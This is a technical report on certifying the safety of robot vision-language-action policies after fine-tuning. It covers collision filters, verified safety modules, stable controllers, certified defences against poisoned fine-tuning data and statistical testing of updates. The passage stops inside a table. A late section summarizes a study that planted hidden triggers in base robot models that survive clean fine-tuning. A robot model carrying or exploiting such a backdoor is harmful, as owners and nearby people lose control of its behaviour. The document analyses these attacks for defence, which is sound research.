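Two other filters deal with moving obstacles. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard in the camera image. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects only the gripper, but it tracks every object and treats all but the one the policy is reaching for as obstacles.

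All three teams used the policy π0.5. The table gives the rates without and with each filter, averaged over the tasks or conditions in each test. The VLSA figures for still obstacles come from re-runs by Wilkinson and colleagues, and those for moving hazards come from re-runs by Agarwal.

| Test and filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
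| Still obstacles, VLSA | 76.9% → 27.0% | 49.1% → 68.1% | 18.3% → 54.4% |
| Still obstacles, full-body filter | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% | 18.3% → 52.1% |
| Moving hazards, VLSA | 65.6% → 35.7% | 62.9% → 62.6% | 29.4% → 44.9% |
| Moving hazards, five ellipsoids | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 29.4% → 50.4% |
| Moving obstacles, attention-guided filter | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% | 21.4% → 55.8% |

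The teams counted collisions and moved obstacles differently, so the last row is not comparable with the two above it. On average, filtering usually reduced task success only slightly, and with still obstacles it raised success, presumably because collisions had been spoiling episodes. Success did fall more on some tasks. For example, the full-body filter lowered it from 49.5% to 39.0% on tasks that vary the target object. Without the extra points around the held object, that filter's overall collision rate rose from 8.8% to 23.3%.

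Two of the experiments come close to testing a filter on a changed policy. Wilkinson and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a physical arm on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana into a bowl, none of which contained obstacles. With the filter on, the arm completed the task in a cluttered scene and avoided a person who kept reaching in, but this was a demonstration without a count of trials. Agarwal halved the number of refinement steps that π0.5 uses to produce an action and shortened its input, which speeds up the policy without changing its weights. In the condition where the hazard moved furthest, task success fell by 4.2 percentage points, while the collision rate with the filter on hardly changed (22.4% before, 22.9% after). That is what one would hope for from a filter that doesn't depend on the policy, but fine-tuning for a new task would change the policy much more.

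### Why filtered robots still collide

The barrier theorem rules out collisions, yet the filtered robots collided in 9% to 36% of episodes. According to Agarwal, the theorem assumes that the hazard stays still, its position and shape are known exactly, the robot starts in a safe state, the command is corrected continuously, and the quadratic program always has a solution. The deployed filter does not fully meet any of these assumptions, and Agarwal presents the reduction in collisions as an empirical result.

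The last assumption matters most for an advance guarantee. With several constraints at once, there may be no command that satisfies them all. Agarwal's filter then executes the policy's own command, so safety depends on the policy at the most dangerous moment. Park and colleagues instead stop the arm, which removes that dependence, but a moving obstacle can still hit the stationary arm.

Perception errors explain only part of the gap. When Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion, collisions in the condition just mentioned fell from 22.4% to 18.4%. The rest must have other causes, such as the unprotected elbow and upper arm, or the approximation the filter uses to predict how each link will move. Outdated hazard positions do far more harm. In another test, the filter kept only 27.6% of its benefit once a hazard had moved 50 millimetres from the position the filter was using.

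Agarwal's filter reduced the number of episodes in which a small physical arm touched the hazard from 11 of 16 to 3 of 16. In this report's terms, all of these results are robustness scores for a particular combination of policy and filter, not certificates.

### A small verified module behind a large model

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) builds the guarantee into the policy's architecture. Its design, FEARL, splits the policy into a large model, called the controller, and a small safety module. The controller condenses the camera images and the instruction into a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers. The safety module chooses the action from z and the readings s of a few dedicated sensors, such as a laser scanner. The module has two layers of 32 neurons, so a verifier can analyse it, although no verifier can handle the controller.

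The safety rules refer only to the sensors. For an indoor robot with 11 laser rays, one rule forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all report something within 0.2 metres. The certificate then has the form

for every s to which a rule applies and every z in the permitted range, the module does not choose a forbidden action.

The permitted range has to be finite, so the controller's output passes through a tanh function, which keeps every component of z between −1 and 1. Because the guarantee covers every z, it holds for any input to the large model, even if the model misinterprets it. Corsi and colleagues explicitly include hallucinations.

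In one version, the controller is a small VLA, SmolVLA, and the safety module has 27 inputs. The verifier certified 91.2% of the input domain in 45 minutes. For inputs outside the certified part, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. In simulation, the shield reduced the share of episodes with a violation from 2.7% to zero. It replaced only 1.13% of the actions, but task success fell from 80.1% to 68.2%. A related version controlled a physical robot for 18 episodes without a collision, while 27.8% of episodes had collisions when the shield was off. At 95% confidence, 18 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 15%.

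The rules are narrow. The rays are 18 degrees apart, or about 6 centimetres at a distance of 0.2 metres. The rule above applies only if all three middle rays are short, so a chair leg that just one ray hits would not trigger it. Corsi and colleagues also point out that a rule such as "do not put a glass near the edge of the table" cannot be written in terms of laser distances.

### Fine-tuning the large model afterwards

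An owner could, it seems, fine-tune the controller of such a robot and keep the certificate. Corsi and colleagues do not discuss this; they train the parts first and then verify the finished module. But the certificate covers every z in the range, so it already covers any vector a fine-tuned controller will send, provided that the module's weights, the tanh step, the sensors and their scaling all stay the same. This would be an advance guarantee for arbitrary changes to a network of any size, which neither SafeAdapt nor a ratio limit can offer.

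This design may limit how much the robot could learn. The frozen module learned to interpret one particular controller's vectors, so a fine-tuned controller would have to express every new behaviour using the same encoding. A gripper that needs new kinds of action would require a new module and a new proof.

There is also a gap in the guarantee itself. The verifier that Corsi and colleagues use relies on sampling. With 99.99% confidence, it ensures that at most a fraction ρ = 0.5% of the certified volume is in fact unsafe. The shield doesn't check actions there, so these errors reach the motors. The resulting limit on the share of steps with a violation is

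ρ × D × (certified share of the domain),

where D is the greatest density with which the robot's inputs concentrate anywhere in the domain. If the inputs spread evenly, D is 1 and the limit for the SmolVLA version is 0.46%. If they crowd evenly into a hundredth of the domain, D is 100 and the limit is 46%. With 27 inputs, crowding is hard to avoid. A robot whose inputs stay within half the range of each one uses less than a hundred-millionth of the volume, and the formula then gives no information.

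Fine-tuning the controller changes D because it changes which vectors the controller sends and which places the robot visits. A new controller could even repeatedly send vectors from the 0.5% where the verifier was wrong. The probabilistic bound would therefore need recalculating after an update, although the statement about every z makes this seem unnecessary.

An exact proof for each certified region would close this gap, and should be feasible because the verifiers described earlier have handled networks with several times as many neurons. For rules as simple as these, the shield could also check every action, which takes almost no computation. The guarantee would then not depend on the module either, and verification would mainly serve to predict how often the shield must intervene. However, Corsi and colleagues argue that checking every step can become too slow with continuous commands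 and many constraints.

### Controllers that are stable for every parameter value

Control theory offers another way to leave the learned component unconstrained. The robot keeps a fixed base controller known to be stable, along with an observer, a model that predicts the next measurement. The learned component receives only the difference between the predicted and actual measurements, and its output is added to the base command. This arrangement is called a Youla parameterization, after one of the engineers who developed it for linear systems in the 1970s.

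The robot that halves its distance s to a target at every step shows why this works. Its base command is −0.5s, and a disturbance w may push it during a step. Suppose that the learned part adds c times the distance itself. The next distance is then (0.5 + c)s + w, and the robot is stable only if c lies between −1.5 and 0.5. If the learned part instead adds c times the last surprise, which is simply the previous push, the next distance is

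0.5s + c·w_previous + w.

The distance now halves at every step once the pushes stop, for any value of c. Fine-tuning can't make the robot unstable, because the learned part reacts only to the pushes and not to the effects of its own commands.

*React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single number c with a recurrent equilibrium network, a neural network with memory that is stable by construction for all parameter values, so ordinary training can change them freely. *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers* (Furieri, 2026) needs only a linear controller that works close to the target as its starting point, but gives a more limited guarantee.

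| System | What holds for every parameter value |
|---|---|
| Linear | Runs from different starts converge, and a small change in the disturbances has a limited effect on the motion |
| Nonlinear, state measured exactly | The same |
| Nonlinear, state partly hidden | The motion stays within a range that depends on the size of the disturbances, but two runs may settle on different paths |
| Nonlinear, with only a linear controller that works near the target | The robot returns to the target from some surrounding region, whose size is unknown |

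The guarantee in the third row is weaker because the stronger property can fail there. Barbara and colleagues construct a one-variable system in which a constant disturbance makes two runs settle on different paths. In Furieri's setting, an update could shrink the region of safe return to a few millimetres without violating the theorem.

The results for every parameter value also assume that the model of the robot is right. Suppose a new motor makes the halving robot move 10% further than commanded. The robot's own commands now cause surprises, and the learned part reacts to them, so the robot is stable only if c lies between −7.25 and 10. Barbara and colleagues deal with errors in the model by limiting how strongly the network may respond, which again restricts the permitted updates.

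These guarantees do not prevent collisions. With the correct model and c = 100, the halving robot is stable, but a push of 1 centimetre sends it a metre away from its target before it returns, and it hits anything in its way. Furieri trained a controller to move a cart with a pendulum past two obstacles, which appeared only as a penalty in the training objective. The stability proof would still hold for a controller trained without that penalty, even if the pendulum swung through the obstacles.

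A VLA could perhaps supply target positions to a controller of this kind. The theorems allow such inputs if they come from outside the loop. But a VLA computes its targets from observations of the robot, which creates a second loop that the theorems do not cover.

### Hidden links between the filter and the policy

A filter is independent of fine-tuning only if nothing it uses changes with the policy. The filter by Park and colleagues does not meet this condition, because it finds the target object by reading one of the policy's attention heads, a component that weights parts of the image. They ran π0.5 for four episodes and chose the head that concentrated most on the target. The filter then removes the target from its list of obstacles. Fine-tuning could make a different head track the target, though nobody has tested whether it does. If it did, the filter might mistake a vase for the target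 and stop protecting it. When no object clearly stands out, the filter treats every object as an obstacle, which is safer but prevents the robot from grasping anything.

The signal also weakens when the policy performs poorly. In 80 episodes of long tasks, early attention to the target predicted success well, so the filter had the poorest information in the episodes that were going wrong.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains a filter that accepts written constraints, such as an object to avoid. When the filter works from images, its input is the internal representation that π0.5 computes from the cameras and the text. If an owner fine-tunes that part of π0.5, the filter receives inputs it was never trained on. Keeping a frozen copy of the original encoder for the filter would solve the problem but would require running two large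 networks.

The link to the policy is clearer when a filter chooses among the policy's own proposals. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) tests a filter that samples up to 16 short action sequences from a VLA, simulates their effects over the next half second, and executes the one with the fewest violations, such as pushing other objects, pressing too hard or tilting a carried object. With the simulator itself as a perfect model, the filter raised the share of safe episodes for π0.5 on a set of long tasks from 70.5% to 94.0%. For π0-FAST, another VLA, it raised the share from 40.4% to 63.4% in one test, so the result depends heavily on the policy. On a set of shorter tasks, when π0.5's first choice was unsafe, there was a 43% chance that none of 64 candidates was safe.

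Bolla's filter therefore also has fallback motions, such as lifting the arm, that don't come from the policy. When the first choice was unsafe, trying only these motions recovered most of the benefit. Such fallbacks remain available after fine-tuning, however bad the new policy's proposals are.

The perfect model is the harder part to replace. On the shorter tasks, a median error of 3.18 millimetres in the objects' positions removed 70% of the safety gain. On the longer ones, a 10% error in friction worsened the filter's choices more than a position error of 9.42 millimetres did. New payloads and surfaces are common reasons for fine-tuning, and they change these quantities.

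A new task also changes what the robot is allowed to touch. The filter by Wilkinson and colleagues removes the target object from its map so that the gripper can reach it, and it currently takes the target from the task description. Somebody has to keep this information correct when the owner teaches the robot a new task.

### Safe actions with no safe future

A command can be safe now and still make an accident unavoidable, as when it brings the braking robot too close to the wall to stop. Tabbara and colleagues use a standard definition that takes this into account. If h(s) is the safety margin in state s, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a, then

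V(s) = min{h(s), the highest V(f(s, a)) over all actions a}.

V is the smallest margin from failure that the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. Where V is negative, no policy can prevent the failure. A filter that keeps V non-negative therefore works whatever the policy does. The barrier function for the wall works for the same reason, because it includes the stopping distance. For a VLA, however, V has to come from a trained network, so the formula no longer guarantees anything.

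Even a correct V does not guarantee that the policy can finish the task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safe dead end", an action that passes the local safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of completing the task safely. Another controller might still complete it from the same position. Whether an action is a dead end therefore depends on the policy, so fine-tuning can create or remove dead ends.

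Wilkinson and colleagues saw something similar. In some failed episodes, the filter pushed the arm off its path, and the policy then kept trying to pick up an object that the filter blocked it from touching. Nguyen and colleagues' method re-ranks a policy's candidate actions using an estimate of what would still be possible after each one. In six simulated settings, it lowered the average safety cost by between 1.9% and 57.5% and kept the success rate within 2.5 percentage points of the original. But the estimate is approximate, and the method reconsiders an action only when an alarm goes off, so it misses dead ends that raise no alarm.

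### Certifying the policy or the whole system

On one view, it doesn't matter if a policy becomes less safe, as long as a filter stops every collision. Only the robot's actual motion can hurt anybody, so the certificate should cover the system as a whole. Wilkinson and colleagues design for this by treating the policy as a planner that need not know about obstacles, and they require neither retraining nor safety data. The braking example supports this view because its theorem holds for any policy, however unsafe.

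Corsi and colleagues instead make verification of the learned module the primary goal and the shield a fallback, because without a certificate for the module nobody knows how much the robot relies on the shield or how much the interventions will reduce its performance. Agarwal's filter corrected about a quarter of all control steps, and someone watching only the robot's motion would not notice how often π0.5 was steering it toward the hazard.

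The disagreement is about how often the filter fails. Suppose that a filter misses 5% of the collisions a policy would cause, and that fine-tuning raises the policy's unfiltered collision rate from 2% to 30% of episodes. The collision rate with the filter then rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, but a test of 100 filtered episodes would still have a 22% chance of showing no collisions. The change would be immediately clear from the filter's log of those episodes, where the number with a prevented collision would rise from about 2 to about 28. This calculation assumes that the filter misses the same fraction of collisions after the update, which is doubtful for a filter that reads the policy's attention.

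If a filter's guarantee is a theorem and someone has checked that its assumptions hold for the new payload and surroundings, it is enough to certify the policy and filter together, and the policy's own safety adds nothing for that hazard. Current filters for VLAs do not meet these conditions. Most of them also cover only collisions, so they do not correct a fine-tuned policy that has started to tilt cups or squeeze too hard.

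Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning with the filter switched on could make the policy rely on the filter even more. The filter would prevent collisions during training, so the reward would not penalize the policy for proposing actions that lead to them. An owner could counter this by subtracting a small amount from the reward each time the filter intervenes.

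## Corrupted fine-tuning data and hidden behaviour

Fine-tuning data can cause harmful behaviour that a collision filter misses, and many people help produce that data. Operators record demonstrations, other staff label episodes as successes or failures, and a fleet may pool data from dozens of sites. Most bad data probably comes from carelessness, but a certificate that holds against an attacker also covers careless mistakes.

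If M is the training procedure and D the fine-tuning data, the adapted parameters are

θ₁ = M(θ₀, D).

When θ₀ and M are fixed, anyone who controls the fine-tuning data D controls the adapted policy. A certificate for that policy must therefore state how much of D can be wrong while its guarantee still holds.

### What counts as one change

Certificates of this kind have the form

for every dataset D̃ that differs from D by at most K changes, the policy trained on D̃ has the required property.

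Researchers count the changes differently. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) counts whole trajectories, whose contents may be arbitrary. Adding or removing a trajectory is one change and replacing one is two, so K = 10 changes covers only five replaced demonstrations. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) counts a replacement as one change. It also considers an attacker who edits single transitions (a state, an action, a reward and the next state) after the recording. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) can limit the size of the changes as well as their number. Up to n examples may change, each input by at most ε and each label by at most ν. For a robot, the input would be a camera image and the label the operator's command.

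The owner sees only the dataset that arrived, not the uncorrupted D. Guarantees about single actions still hold, because the distance between two datasets is the same in both directions. If no set of K changes to the arrived dataset would alter an action, then undoing the attacker's K changes would not alter it either.

### COPA: a vote among separately trained policies

COPA limits how many policies a bad trajectory can reach:

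1. A fixed rule assigns each trajectory to one of u groups, using only that trajectory's own content.
2. The same algorithm trains one policy on each group.
3. At run time the policies vote, and the action with the most votes wins.

Suppose 40 of 50 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to drive on, so braking leads by 30. Each changed trajectory affects one policy, and switching that policy's vote from braking to driving on cuts the lead by two. Braking is still ahead after 14 such changes and tied after 15. In general, an action still wins after K changes if its lead is greater than 2K. The proof holds for any learning algorithm as long as the policies are trained separately, and it needs no confidence level because the method counts every vote.

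The number of policies limits how many changes to the dataset the vote is certain to survive. With 50 policies, even a unanimous vote is certain to survive only 24 changes, however large the dataset. The road-crossing game Freeway had 121,892 recorded trajectories, so the limit was about 0.02% of the data.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes over the last few states, which helps if the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. The table shows results for 50 policies and the simplest of their three learning algorithms. The games ran for up to 1,000 steps and the motorway task for 30.

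| Task | Changes tolerated, average over states | Reward, one policy trained on all the data | Reward, vote on the current state | Reward, votes over four states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Breakout | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 |
| Motorway driving | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 |

Freeway players mostly walk forwards, so the longer vote did no harm there. It did serious harm in Breakout, where the paddle has to keep changing direction to meet the ball, although scores varied greatly between runs, so the drop from 97.6 to 60.3 is uncertain. An average of 2.1 changes is a weak guarantee, especially because the policies probably agree least in the states where the choice is hardest.

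To certify the total reward, COPA reuses CROP's tree search but follows every action the policy could choose if K changes were made to the data. The search still needs a deterministic environment. It covered 400 steps of Freeway and 75 steps of Breakout, in which the policy scored only four and two points, respectively, without any corruption.

The method would be hard to apply to a VLA. Owners often fine-tune with 50 to 100 demonstrations, and splitting these among 50 policies would leave each with only one or two. Every decision would also take 50 network evaluations. With one version of the vote, the time to play an episode of Freeway rose from 2.5 to 79 seconds. Voting on continuous joint commands is also difficult, because 50 policies will hardly ever propose exactly the same one.

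### Noise in training instead of a vote

Liu and colleagues avoid dividing the data by using differential privacy, a technique for hiding any one person's record in a dataset. Training limits how far a single record can push each update and then adds random noise. As a result, changing a few records has only a small effect on the probability of any outcome of training:

P(outcome with D̃) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with D) + δ.

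Here ε and δ are small numbers that grow with the number of changed records. (This ε has nothing to do with the size of a disturbance.) The same inequality limits the reward. If J is the average reward after training on D, and b is the highest possible reward, then the average reward after training on D̃ is at least

e^(−ε) · (J − bδ).

In the simplest case, δ is zero and ε is proportional to the number of changed records. If each corrupted trajectory adds 0.01 to ε and J is 16, the guaranteed reward is 13.1 with 20 corrupted trajectories and 8.0 with 69. Computing the bound requires no tree search, so it also covers random environments, continuous actions and episodes of any length. But J is an average over the random noise of training as well as over episodes, so a particular trained network could do worse than the bound.

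The guarantee for single actions applies only when the robot chooses from a list of actions. Liu and colleagues train 50 policies, each with noisy updates, and estimate how often the policies choose each action. If they choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, the first remains the more common choice as long as 0.9 · e^(−ε) is greater than 0.1 · e^ε, again with δ = 0. This allows an ε of up to about 1.10, or 109 trajectories at 0.01 each.

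The next table gives the average number of changes an action tolerated, at 99.9% confidence. The noise level is relative to the limit on each record's influence.

| Game and training | Reward without corruption | Transitions tolerated | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none certified | none certified |
| Freeway, noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
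| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | not covered | 10.1 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none certified | none certified |
| Breakout, noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | not covered | 6.6 |

In Freeway, the noisy policies tolerated far more corruption than COPA for about the same reward. In Breakout, the weakest noise gave a worse guarantee than COPA, and the strongest reduced the reward by 30%. With another learning algorithm, the strongest noise reduced the Breakout reward from 389.3 to 102.7. The method also worked with the continuous actions of HalfCheetah, where the reward fell from 96.5 without noise to between 83.4 and 90.5 with it.

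A Freeway trajectory in this dataset has about 2,000 transitions, so a guarantee against 128 changed transitions does not cover even one recording that has been falsified throughout. An owner who distrusts a demonstrator therefore needs a guarantee against changed trajectories.

The headline comparison with COPA is misleading. Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps at least half the Freeway reward with 7.17% of the trajectories corrupted, against 0.008% for COPA. But their dataset had 976 trajectories, and COPA's percentage appears to refer to its original dataset of 121,892. If so, their method tolerates about 70 corrupted trajectories and COPA tolerates about 10, which is a sevenfold improvement rather than the 900-fold one the percentages suggest. For Breakout, the same conversion gives roughly 75 trajectories for their method and 16 for COPA.

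Neither team fine-tuned an existing robot policy. Differential privacy works best when each record is a tiny part of the data, but in a set of 100 demonstrations, each one is 1% of the data. Hiding one demonstration's influence would presumably take enough noise to obscure much of the new task as well.

### Abstract Gradient Training: enclosing every possible result

The method of Sosnin and colleagues, Abstract Gradient Training, analyses ordinary training without splitting the data or adding noise. It keeps an interval around every weight and widens it at each step, so that the intervals always contain whatever weights the permitted data could have produced. (It uses interval bound propagation, extended from the network's outputs to its gradients.)

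In a simple example, a policy with one weight w computes a speed command wx from an input x. Training reduces the squared error (wx − y)², where y is the operator's command, and the gradient with respect to w is 2x(wx − y). The batch has four demonstrations, all with x = 1, and their commands are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The weight starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. One of the four commands may be wrong by up to 0.2.

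1. With the data as recorded, the gradients are −0.6, −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. Their average is −0.9, so the step moves the weight from 0.5 to 0.59.
2. An error of 0.2 in one command changes its gradient by 0.4 and the average by 0.1. The average therefore lies between −1.0 and −0.8.
3. The new weight lies between 0.58 and 0.60.

At the second step, the gradient depends on a weight that is already uncertain. Interval arithmetic combines the smallest weight with the gradient for the largest, and vice versa, although no single training run has both values. It therefore gives a range of 0.640 to 0.684 for the weight, while the true range is 0.644 to 0.680. The difference between the two ranges soon becomes very large.

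| Training steps | Width of the computed interval | True width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.044 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.089 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.099 |
| 50 | 910 | 0.100 |

Training pulls different starting weights together because they all move towards the same average command. The intervals don't capture this effect and grow by a fifth at every step, in addition to the width added by new corruption. With one bad command in a batch of 400, every computed width would be 100 times smaller, but the growth rate would be the same.

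The bound is looser still when the model has many weights, because the method picks the n most harmful examples separately for each weight. If an attacker can insert arbitrary examples, their gradients can be arbitrarily large, so training must also clip every component of each gradient to between −κ and κ. The n bad examples can then add at most nκ to each component of the summed gradient. The calculation allows n bad examples in every batch, which overestimates an attacker who is limited to n in the whole dataset.

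A later paper, *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), measured how loose the intervals were for a model with ten parameters, trained for 14 steps on 128 points, one of which could have a wrong label. The intervals had a total width of 339.7 and took 2.2 seconds to compute. An exact optimization over the whole training run reduced the width to 15.3 but took 54 minutes. The team also tried every possible wrong label, which confirmed that the exact optimization had found the true limits for each parameter. A method that takes nearly an hour for ten parameters is impractical for billions, so limits for larger models have to come from the loose intervals.

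### The models it has handled

Two experiments in the 2024 paper involve fine-tuning, and both train only the last part of a small image network. One network separates healthy from diseased retinal scans. Sosnin and colleagues trained it without the rarest disease, then fine-tuned its dense layer of 100 neurons on batches of 6,000 scans. Half the scans in each batch showed that disease, and their labels might be wrong. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original network until about 600 labels per batch could be wrong, or 20% of the scans showing the rarest disease.

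The guarantee was strong for wrong labels but much weaker for altered images, and it nearly vanished when the attacker could also alter the scan at test time. In that last case, changes of 0.009 to the inputs brought the guaranteed accuracy below 50%, even with no corrupted training data.

The other network, PilotNet, predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. The team fine-tuned its dense layers (100, 50 and 10 neurons) on a video with difficult lighting, assuming that some of the recorded angles were slightly wrong. One test allowed 300 wrong angles per batch, each off by up to 0.01. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the new video, and the guaranteed limit on the error rose with the number of wrong angles and how far off they were. The enclosure itself added only 11 seconds to each step, which took 42 seconds without it.

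Both experiments made only two passes over the data, and the PilotNet experiment used batches of 10,000 images. The method often needs batches this large and training this short to give a useful guarantee, and wider or deeper networks make the guarantee looser still. A robot owner who trains for thousands of steps on 100 demonstrations meets neither condition.

For wrong labels on handwritten digits, a voting ensemble of 3,000 networks had a higher guaranteed accuracy than Abstract Gradient Training in every setting compared. But training the ensemble took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

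### Comparing the enclosure with a safe region

If the enclosure lies inside a safe parameter region, every permitted dataset leads to a safe policy. When both are boxes, checking this takes two comparisons per weight. The largest safe box for the two-weight policy ran from 2.5 to 3.5 for the first weight and from 3 to 5 for the second. If corrupted data could only lead to a first weight between 2.6 and 3.1 and a second between 4.0 and 4.7, the policy would still pick action A. If the enclosure extends outside the region, the check is inconclusive, because the enclosure may be too wide.

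SafeAdapt's clipping already gives the same guarantee for the source task, however corrupt the data is. The enclosure is more useful for the new task, where it could show whether a few bad demonstrations can make the robot pour too fast. The two can be combined by clipping the ends of each interval to the box, as training does with each weight, so that the enclosure never grows wider than the box.

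Computing the enclosure requires the owner's dataset, so a manufacturer can't do it before release. If gradients are clipped, however, the manufacturer can give a looser guarantee that holds for any data. In plain gradient descent, each step moves a weight by at most the learning rate times the clipping threshold κ. With a learning rate of 0.0001, κ = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, no weight can move by more than 0.01. An owner could keep to these settings without measuring anything. But 0.01 is more than the 0.0083 that Weng and colleagues could certify for the last layer of their digit network, and 5,000 times what they could certify for layer 7.

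Of these experiments, the PilotNet one is closest to control, but it used recorded video, in which a wrong steering angle does not change the next image. It also compared the enclosure with a limit on prediction error rather than with a region of safe policies. SafeAdapt's grid worlds would be a good place to try the full comparison because the safe boxes already exist there.

### A fault that was there before fine-tuning

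All of these methods take the base model as given, which leaves a serious gap. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in base VLAs, so that the robot behaved normally until a particular everyday object came into view. The trigger still worked after they fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting owner would.

Their attack score was 95.3% for OpenVLA on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, and 79.8% on a real robot arm. For π0.5 on LIBERO it was 85.9%. These scores are not shares of episodes. They combine the loss of success when the trigger is present with how well the policy still works when it is absent. The underlying success rates are easier to interpret:

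| Fine-tuned policy | Success without the trigger | Success with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four sets of LIBERO tasks | 92% to 98% | 0% to 5% |
| Real arm, average of three tasks | 28% | 5% |

The simulated result is much clearer than the result on the real arm, where even an untampered policy succeeded in only 29% of attempts, so the attack could not lower the success rate much. Both results measure failure at the task, which need not involve a dangerous movement. An earlier attack scored only 31.7% on LIBERO after the same kind of fine-tuning. Clean data can therefore weaken a hidden fault, but an owner cannot rely on it to do so.

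A certificate about fine-tuning data does not cover hidden behaviour that was already in the base model, because the fine-tuning data in this case were clean. The certificate holds for every dataset D̃, but it treats the base model's weights θ₀ as fixed. Abstract Gradient Training starts with a zero-width interval around θ₀, whatever behaviour those weights produce. Differential privacy limits the influence of the owner's records but not the influence of the base model.

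If an owner used COPA and fine-tuned 50 copies of a tampered model on separate groups of demonstrations, all 50 might react to the trigger in the same way. The vote would then be unanimous, and the harmful action would receive the highest possible certificate of stability. COPA covers all of training when every policy starts from scratch, but for a VLA that would mean repeating the original training on each part of the original data.

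Limits on updates may make things worse, because a small safe region or a strict ratio limit keeps the adapted policy close to the released one and so helps preserve any faults in the released policy. A region computed for a list of dangerous situations would expose the trigger only if the list included images that contain it.

Zhou and colleagues suggest certifying robustness under adaptation as one defence. Such a certificate would have to cover the trigger as a disturbance of the robot's observations, but a trigger such as an object on the table is a far larger change than smoothing methods can certify. A filter that doesn't depend on the policy would still stop the robot from colliding with something when triggered, but it wouldn't stop the robot from refusing to do its job. Testing can reveal the hidden behaviour only if the trigger is in the test scene.

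## Statistical testing of each updated policy

An owner without an advance guarantee can test every new version before releasing it. This works with any policy and any kind of fine-tuning, even when a closed service does it, because the tester only has to run the robot and count the results. But each new version needs its own tests, and robot time is expensive.

### Three questions about a new version

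A tester may want to know any of three things:

1. Is the failure rate below a fixed limit, such as 0.1%?
2. Is the new version no worse than the old one, within a stated margin?
3. Is the new version better?

Robot studies mostly address the third question and leave the first one open. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), one update to a physical robot's policy raised its success rate over 20 test trials from 35% to 70%. If the two policies were equally good, the new one would do this much better less than 3% of the time, so the update was probably a real improvement, but the new version still failed six times in 20.

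A test that finds no improvement doesn't show that the updated policy is no worse. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, ran one policy 100 times in each of two mixes of scenes. It succeeded in 68% of attempts in one mix and 59% in the other, and their test could not tell whether the difference was real. If those were the true rates, detecting the difference would take about 500 trials in each mix. An owner who reads "no significant difference" as "no worse" could therefore accept an update that lowers the success rate by nine percentage points.

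A clear improvement answers the second question for the tested tasks. But most updates are meant to add a new task and leave performance on the old ones unchanged, and a version exactly as good as the old one passes a test for improvement only by chance. Such comparisons also take many episodes when failures are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update has halved the failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1%, a tester needs roughly 18,500 episodes of each version.

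The first question still has to be answered because, with a margin of five percentage points, an update could satisfy the second while raising the failure rate from 0.1% of episodes to 5.1%.

### The cost of 52 certificates

Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes 2,995 episodes without a failure, according to the zero-failure bound. At three minutes per episode, that is about 150 hours, so a single robot running continuously could test about one version a week.

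Each test has a 5% chance of passing a policy that is slightly over the limit. If all 52 weekly versions in a year were slightly over it, the chance that at least one would pass is 93%. To keep the total chance of a wrong certificate at 5%, the tester can divide that 5% equally among the versions, which allows each about 0.1%. Each version then needs about 6,944 episodes without a failure. These take 347 hours, slightly more than two robots can complete in a week of non-stop testing. The year's total would be about 361,000 episodes.

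Such a strict test also rejects many good policies. A policy that fails in 0.01% of episodes, a tenth of the allowed rate, has a 50% chance of failing at least once in 6,944 episodes. The tester can decide beforehand to allow one failure, but for a single test at 95% confidence, this raises the number of episodes needed from 2,995 to about 4,740.

### Sharing the permitted error over a series

Equal shares require the tester to know in advance how many versions there will be. Shares that shrink with each version avoid this. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) starts from the fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, whose total never exceeds one, however many versions there are. Used alone, these fractions mean that later versions need more and more testing to certify.

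Tangri and Calliess therefore reuse a version's share of the error budget for the next version if the first one passes. They can do this because the budget limits the chance of releasing any unsafe version at all. If the version that passed was safe, its share is unused. If it was unsafe, the series already contains an unsafe release, and a second one does not change whether the guarantee held. The method also reserves part of the budget for further attempts after a rejection.

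The table applies these rules to the zero-failure test with a limit of 0.1%.

| How the tester shares a total error of 5% | Episodes for the 1st version | Episodes for the 52nd version |
|---|---|---|
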